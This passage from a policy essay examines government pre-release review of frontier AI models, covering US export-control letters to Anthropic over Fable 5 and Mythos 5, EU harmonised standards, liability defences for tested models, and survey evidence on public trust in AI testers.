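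Because the scheme is voluntary, a developer that gives in to an informal request also has no refusal to appeal against. A licensing law would normally require officials to put a refusal in writing and let the company appeal.

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points out that export rules have long included public thresholds for encryption and computer hardware, while officials kept their assessment methods secret. With a public threshold of this kind, a developer could at least know that a review was likely.

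Thresholds based on training compute are the most predictable but also the crudest. A company can calculate before training whether a model will pass 10²⁶ operations, but additional training that takes little compute can later make a smaller model dangerous. A threshold based on capability tracks danger more closely, but the developer learns the model's score only after testing. Lawmakers therefore have to give up some certainty to get accuracy, even if they publish everything.

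### Whether the scheme is a licence in practice

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, gave the order's critics their best evidence at a House hearing in July. A member asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway (S&P Global, 2026). If a company may lose its market for not volunteering, the order comes close to requiring permission.

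Some supporters of the order had predicted this. In *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), ICLE, a law and economics research centre, welcomed the ban on mandatory licensing but warned that the review could become a gatekeeping system that favours established companies.

David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, had the same worry about an earlier draft. Lawfare reports that he helped stop the planned signing in May, reportedly because a voluntary review could become a licensing requirement. The final version satisfied him. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* quotes him calling the cut from 90 days to 30 a "game changer", because developers could comply without delaying releases. He added that officials intended the order to cover only a large jump in cyber capability, not a minor update such as Opus 4.7 to 4.8.

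These protections are real, but they cover less than Sacks suggests. The ban on licensing does not apply to export law, which is the source of Kessler's tools. De Mooy notes that the order leaves open when the 30-day period starts, what would justify an extension and what happens when the period ends. She proposes that the developer should then be free to release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power and give their reasons. This would let companies plan releases around the limit. Sacks's assurance about minor updates would also give more certainty if it were in the order rather than in a social media post.

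The scheme is not a licence in law, but a developer with a very capable model doesn't know what would make refusal safe.

### The Mythos 5 and Fable 5 dispute

Kessler's bureau had used one of those tools a month before he testified. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners on 9 June 2026. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, Lutnick forbade the company to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

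Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, said officials had given the company only verbal evidence of one narrow way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it. It switched both models off for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time.

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets the bureau tell one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, and a statute allowing interim controls on emerging technology. But the letter applied to foreign nationals from every country and did not identify a military-intelligence use.

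It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export", but only if the technology is released to that person. Fable 5 users send prompts and get answers without seeing the weights or the code. The government could reply that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers and training on them. The Harvard essay finds this argument unconvincing, because export rules don't treat the release of ordinary compiled software as a deemed export, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

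In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, written before the letter became public, Rozenshtein (2026) was more willing to accept the government's authority. He wrote that some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology, for example if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. But he noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

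The two sides also disagreed about the facts. Sacks claimed that the bypass could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that every model the company tried, including several weaker ones, could reproduce the one working exploit the bypass had produced. Kessler told Congress that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. He also confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and said the law did not require them to. The government could best support its case by publishing that evaluation with the dangerous details removed.

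On 26 June the department allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, which Lutnick confirmed on X (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 became available to the public again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though the filter also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to important new models, technical staff to help test them and computing power for research. The government had published no conditions for lifting the controls, so Anthropic got them lifted by negotiating.

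No court decided whether the letter was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a customer, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order. It dropped the case after the controls ended, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. If a company had continued, the court might have dismissed its case as moot, meaning there was no longer a live dispute. In an earlier case, the State Department ended its policy of refusing a company's export licence applications while an appeal was pending. The D.C. Circuit (2007) then dismissed the appeal as moot and set aside the lower court's judgment.

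Export-control decisions are hard to challenge in any case, because Congress has exempted most of them from the usual law under which courts review federal agencies. A company therefore has to argue that officials violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded their powers. The regulations allow some appeals within the department, but these go to Kessler, the Under Secretary.

The best defence of the letter is that governments sometimes have to act before they can write a rule. If officials believed that the public could reach Mythos 5's hacking abilities through Fable 5, waiting months for public comments would have been reckless. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) quotes Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher who thought Anthropic had invited the controls by describing its own product as so dangerous. But urgency doesn't justify withholding the reasons for the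 order or the conditions for lifting it. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick for both, and asked whether he had judged other companies' models by the same standard.

Anthropic has since proposed a way to score jailbreaks, which it drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The score depends on how much capability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it. According to Anthropic, the June bypass would score low on the first measure. An agreed scale would help officials explain when they will act, but they should not leave developers to score jailbreaks of their own models.

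### Planning a release date

Suppose Larch will be ready on 1 March. If the government covers it, officials will have the model for 30 days, and then trusted partners will have it for 14, about as long as OpenAI's partners had exclusive access to GPT-5.6. General sale would begin on 14 April.

Suppose the government has published a threshold that covers any model that breaks into a specified simulated network in at least half of its attempts. In January the developer runs a near-final version 100 times, and it succeeds 20 times. The Wilson interval for its success rate is about 13% to 29%, well below half, so the developer can safely choose 1 March for the release. It can promise a hospital group access on that day and agree to pay a penalty if it is late. If the model had succeeded 70 times, the developer would have planned for 14 April from the start.

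It could also insure against a mistake. A policy that paid $100,000 for each day of government delay would pay $4.4 million for the full 44 days. If an insurer that had seen the test results put the chance of a 44-day delay at 5%, the expected payout would be $220,000.

The same 20 successes are much less useful under a secret threshold, because the developer knows neither the pass mark nor the tasks. It can ask officials about a model still in development, but the order sets no deadline for an answer, and further training could change that answer. A cautious developer would promise customers 14 April, or a date "subject to government review". A rival that knows its model is too weak to be covered can promise 1 March.

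The insurer would also struggle to price the policy. If it could only put the chance of delay between 5% and 60%, the expected payout could be from $220,000 to $2.64 million. It might also suspect that officials had given the developer bad news that the developer could not share. It would probably charge a premium near the top of that range or refuse to cover government action.

The hospital group faces some of this uncertainty. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues warn in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the review could delay access to new capabilities for companies that rely on frontier models. A published threshold would reduce that risk, but it would not have helped Anthropic's customers in June, because Lutnick's letter arrived three days after the release and concerned a flaw in the safeguards. Customers also need to know when the government can withdraw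 a model already on sale. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises them to find every tool that depends on a restricted model and prepare to switch it to another model.

### Europe's late standards

The EU relies on public technical standards to make its rules predictable. For example, the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate and secure, but leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards. The Commission requests these from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC and lists the finished ones in the EU's Official Journal. If a company follows a listed standard, authorities presume that it meets the legal duties the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity"), though they can still prove otherwise. A company can also show that it complies in another way, but with less certainty that the authorities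 will agree.

Companies used to have to buy many harmonised standards. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that these standards form part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in access to them. Once a standard has been written, the ruling makes it easier for companies to know the rules in advance.

The Commission asked for the AI standards in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed that date. Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect six days earlier moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

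The amendment spared most companies the worst position, which is to have a duty in force and no standard explaining how to meet it. But it also disadvantaged companies that had spent money to be ready on time. Because lawmakers moved the date less than a week before it arrived, the new date is harder to believe, and some companies may wait to see whether lawmakers move it again.

Even late public standards give companies more certainty than no public standards. Companies can read the Act now, comment on the drafts and start work on requirements that are unlikely to change, such as keeping records of tests. American developers can do none of this with the NSA's threshold. Companies would have more certainty if lawmakers made each duty start, say, a year after the relevant standard was published, although slow standards bodies could then delay the law indefinitely.

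The amendment did not postpone the duties on developers of general-purpose models. Until harmonised standards for these models exist, developers can use the code of practice to show that they comply. The code does not give signatories a presumption of conformity, so it protects them less than a listed standard would.

### Passing a test as a defence in court

A developer also needs to know whether it will have to compensate people its model harms. Companies would like a passed evaluation or a certificate to protect them from liability. Without that protection, a company cannot know in advance that it has done enough, however much it tests, because a jury that has seen a disaster may easily conclude that the developer should have prevented it. Testing can even weaken the company's defense, because a victim's lawyers can use an internal report that warned of the danger. Legal protection would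 give developers a reason to look harder for problems and to accept outside checks.

The argument against shielding certified developers from liability is that a certificate shows too little to justify this protection, especially when the developer has chosen and paid the tester. If the certificate defeated every claim, people harmed because of a poor test could not recover their losses from the developer. The developer would also have less reason to fix dangers that the standard does not cover.

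American law on medical devices offers a possible compromise, in which manufacturers get strong protection from lawsuits only where the government has thoroughly examined and approved the product. Congress barred states from adding certain safety requirements to the federal ones, and the Supreme Court decided when this prevented patients from suing. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it let a claim proceed over a device that officials had cleared because it resembled an older one, a process that took about 20 hours on average. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it blocked claims over a device that had gone through full approval, which took about 1,200 hours. No American body approves AI models, so developers have a weak case for the same protection.

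Enacted law mostly treats testing as evidence rather than a complete defence. American courts usually let a company cite its compliance with safety rules, but a jury can still find that it should have done more. California's SB 813 ended up without automatic protection from lawsuits. Since January 2026, a separate California law has barred defendants from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

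A Texas law that took effect the same month forbids, among other things, building AI intended to encourage self-harm or crime, but it includes a narrow defence. A company can avoid liability for a violation that it discovers through red-teaming, or through an internal review if it also substantially follows a recognised framework such as NIST's. The defence applies to cases that the state's attorney general brings under that law, so it doesn't stop an injured person from suing under ordinary law. The defence rewards a company for finding its own mistakes, which is easier to justify than rewarding a good score.

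A new EU directive on product liability covers products, including software, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the company was negligent. Courts will presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to. Following a harmonised standard should therefore help a company show that it broke no rule, but a company that followed one or holds a certificate can still be liable. The directive exempts companies from liability for a defect that exists because the law required it, but this exemption does not cover defects that result from following a voluntary standard.

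Classified results would be of little use to either side in an American court. A developer that had passed the NSA's review probably couldn't show the jury what the review covered, and a victim's lawyers couldn't check whether the review had missed the danger that caused the harm.

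## Effects on public trust

Politicians and companies often recommend outside testing as a way to increase public trust in AI. But advertising can increase trust too, so a rise in trust doesn't show that the tests are any good.

### Trust and trustworthiness

In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguishes trust from trustworthiness. Trust is an attitude people hold towards an institution, while trustworthiness depends on the institution itself, including its honesty, competence and reliability. Investors trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff too much, and parents who thought the MMR vaccine more dangerous than measles trusted doctors too little. In a later talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill said that "more trust is not an intelligent aim". She wants people to trust those who deserve it and no one else.

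If trust in a government testing institute rose from 40% to 60% in a year when ministers stopped it from publishing bad results, that would be a failure, because more people would trust a body that had become less reliable.

According to O'Neill, an audit should give the institution a reason to behave well and give non-experts evidence they can use. A long system card may do the first and fail at the second. She points out that trust in many institutions fell during the decades when governments were demanding more audits and targets. This doesn't prove that the audits caused the fall, and she accepts that malpractice explains some of it. In another lecture, published by the University of Cambridge, she argues that guarantees are always incomplete, so people have to trust someone in the end. If an accreditor checks the auditors of AI companies, for example, somebody still has to trust the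 accreditor.

### Whom Americans want to test AI

In 2025 the polling company Gallup asked American adults who should run safety tests on AI systems before release. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that 72% chose independent experts, well ahead of the government and the companies. The percentages add up to more than 100%, so people could evidently choose more than one answer.

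Anthropic (2026) instead asked Americans whom they trusted to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. YouGov surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. The three groups ranked in the same order.

| | Should test AI before release (Vigers and Lall) | Trusted to make decisions about AI (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent experts | 72% | 43% |
| Government | 48% | 20% (federal) |
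| AI companies | 37% | 15% |

Anthropic supports mandatory independent testing, so it has an interest in the subject, but the survey's results were unflattering to companies like it. The gap between the columns suggests that people may want experts to run tests but not to decide which models go on sale.

Both surveys concern broad categories. O'Neill warns that people's attitude to a type of professional can differ from their judgement of a particular one. Someone who likes the idea of independent experts may think less of Accenture after learning that Anthropic pays it.

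In June 2026, while Anthropic and the government were in dispute over Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 adults whom they trusted more to determine whether the model was safe. In its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 30% trusted the government more and 14% trusted Anthropic more. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) emphasised that the government had twice as much support. But 56% said they did not know enough about the situation to have an opinion, and the survey did not offer an independent evaluator as an answer.

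In the same survey, 89% supported making companies publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, and the same share supported review by independent evaluators before deployment. Respondents could only support or oppose each idea, and the questions included no arguments against either. *AI Toplines* (2026), a poll by the advocacy group AIPI, is a better test of how firm such support is. AIPI told 1,007 likely voters that government testing could catch serious risks, but also that it could slow American AI and give officials too much influence over companies. After reading both arguments, 59% supported government testing and 23% opposed it. When asked which kind of review they preferred, 65% chose required review and 22% chose voluntary review.

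In autumn 2026, Quinnipiac University found that 86% of Americans would make AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, according to the Egyptian news report *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, from El Balad. Quinnipiac also found that 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders.

In May 2026, CBS News (2026) and YouGov asked 2,064 US adults whether US government policy would make sure that AI is used in appropriate ways. About two-thirds said no, with 47% answering "probably will not" and 20% "certainly will not". The question covered all uses of AI and all kinds of policy, so the result is weak evidence of what people think of the Commerce Department's testing centre or the NSA in particular. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on 2,051 adults, reported that people wanted companies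 and the government to manage AI together and tended to doubt that companies would do it responsibly alone.

### Opinion in Britain and other countries

Before the British AI summit of 2023, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government body, commissioned a survey in nine countries, including France, Germany, Italy, South Korea and the United States. Most people in every country agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI, from 59% in Japan to 76% in Britain and Singapore. These figures may be a little high, because people tend to agree with statements that pollsters put to them. They also predate most of the events that made AI testing controversial.

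The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 UK residents for *How do people feel about AI?* (2025). Of those surveyed, 88% thought it important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm, a power UK AISI does not have.

None of these surveys asked Europeans to choose between a national institute, the EU's AI Office and a private evaluator. European lawmakers therefore have good evidence that the public wants testing, but much weaker evidence about whose results it would believe.

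### Party politics

Americans of both parties support testing, but their confidence in the government depends heavily on who is in power. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares surveys from 2024, when Joe Biden was president, and February 2026. The share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 54% to 74%, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. The national figure rose by only five points because these shifts partly offset each other.

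Support for the tests themselves is less partisan. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI* describes a May 2026 YouGov poll of 1,000 Americans in which 90% of Trump voters and 79% of Harris voters supported a White House plan to vet models. Many Democrats thus seem to want the government to test AI even though they doubt that the government can regulate it. If the testing centre's staff report informally to a White House office, these Democrats have a reason to doubt a favourable result, and Republicans would have the same reason under a Democratic president.

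The public might initially trust a military tester more. Gallup (2026) found in June that 61% of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the military, compared with 27% for the presidency and 20% for large technology companies. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, but people who trust the military may have less confidence in an agency that intercepts communications.

Supporters of government testing can reply that an elected government is more accountable than any private evaluator. Voters can remove a president, Congress can question officials and cut their budgets, and courts can order agencies to release records. Nobody elects the people who run METR or Apollo Research. In the June survey by Verasight, 49% said the government should generally have the final say in safety disputes with AI companies, and 15% said the companies should.

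Voters can punish elected governments for their mistakes, which is a strong argument for letting those governments decide what to do about a dangerous model. The argument is weaker for letting them control what the public learns about the tests, because voters can't punish a mistake they don't know about. Elections are also a crude way to judge an obscure agency. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

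Statistical agencies face a similar problem, since governments pay them to produce figures that may embarrass ministers. Many publish on dates fixed in advance, so that politicians can't delay bad news without anyone noticing. A testing institute could do the same by committing to publish a summary within, say, 60 days of a model's release. But a timetable does not protect staff from being dismissed. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after it published weak employment figures.

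### Whether secrecy lowers trust

Hickok argues that classified testing undermines public trust in the United States and abroad. This is plausible because people who cannot see the evidence have to rely on the tester's reputation. But nobody seems to have measured trust in the American testing centre before and after the White House stopped its public reports. The surveys show that people want companies to publish test results, but they don't show that secrecy changes whom people trust.

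Democrats had already lost confidence by February 2026, four months before the centre stopped publishing, so that decision cannot have caused the loss. More than half of the people in Verasight's survey couldn't judge a dispute that had taken a popular model off the market, so few had probably noticed the missing technical reports. Secrecy may damage trust more among journalists, researchers and foreign officials, who use such reports and interpret them for others.

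The best experimental evidence comes from medicine. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Some participants read a clear description of a vaccine's drawbacks and others read vague reassurance. The clear description made people less willing to take the vaccine but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered trust and did not make people more willing to take the vaccine.

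An institute that publishes a model's failures might see the same pattern, with fewer people using the model and more believing the institute. Both results would be good if the model was unsafe. But the experiments measured immediate reactions to short texts about a product that participants might soon be offered. They can't show how people would react to years of alarming reports about AI, or to a secret test they had barely heard of.

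### Labels, grades and certificates

A certificate or label is easier to understand than a test report. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302. They found that a certification label increased people's trust in AI systems and willingness to use them, especially when the stakes were high. Interviewees thought labels could reduce worries about privacy more easily than worries about a system's performance.

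The study shows that a label can persuade people, but not that it helps them tell a good system from a bad one. To test that, researchers would also need to vary the quality of the audit. They could tell one group that a named evaluator had full access to a model for four months, and another that a firm chosen by the developer had sent the model questions for two days. Suppose 60% of the first group and 58% of the second trusted the model, compared with 40% of people who saw no label. The label would then have increased trust by about the same amount regardless of the audit's quality.

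*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2011) found that websites displaying a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Dubious companies had more to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe did not check applicants thoroughly enough to keep them out. An AI certificate that is easy to get might also attract dubious companies.

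The evidence from food safety is disputed. Los Angeles County started making restaurants display hygiene grades in 1998. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores improved, customers took notice of the grades and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) attributed the apparent health benefit to a salmonella outbreak that had distorted the comparison. Restaurants may have got better at passing inspections without making their food safer, much as a developer can raise a benchmark score without making its model safer.

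### Relying on another country's tests

Most countries will never have an institute like UK AISI, so they will have to use other countries' results or do without. Hickok predicts that very few foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use, though the executive order does not create such a certificate. Public opinion gives the prediction some support. *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), a Pew survey of 25 countries, found that a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, while 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China.

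Regulators in other fields rely on one another without assuming that every foreign agency does reliable work. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its European counterparts recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories. They first assessed each other's inspection systems, and the FDA did not finish recognising all 28 EU members until July 2019. Each side can still send its own inspectors.

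Common Criteria, a more limited arrangement for security testing of computer products, has more than 30 member countries. Members check one another's certification bodies, but generally have to accept foreign certificates only up to a fairly low level of assurance. Governments want to do their own testing of products that protect their secrets. They would probably insist on the same exception for AI models that can break into networks.

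The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show how quickly countries can stop relying on another country's regulator. After the second crash in March 2019, China and the EU grounded the aircraft before the American regulator did. The EU's aviation agency had kept enough engineers to carry out its own review later, and it approved the plane's return about two months after the Americans did. A country that relied entirely on the American centre or UK AISI for AI testing would have nobody to notice if their work got worse.

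To trust another country's AI test results, a government would need a full account of how the testers set up the test and whether the developer or a politician had changed the report. Partners could repeat a sample of one another's tests, as researchers in Gujarat did with pollution readings. If an American team reported 60 successes in 100 attempts and a British team got 8 in 20, the difference could easily be due to chance. If the British team got 4 in 20, the two teams should compare their setups.

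Repeating tests requires access to the models, and the September 2026 dispute showed that Washington can interrupt Britain's access. An agreement between governments could set when a partner receives a model and require written reasons for any delay. Some American voters would object. In an AIPI poll that presented arguments for and against shared international safety standards, 55% supported them and 26% opposed them, but among Republicans support was 49% and opposition 33%.

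Close allies could also exchange classified results through their intelligence agencies, as they already do with other secrets. A British minister might then have good reason to believe an American finding but be unable to show Parliament the evidence, so British voters would have to trust both governments without seeing it.
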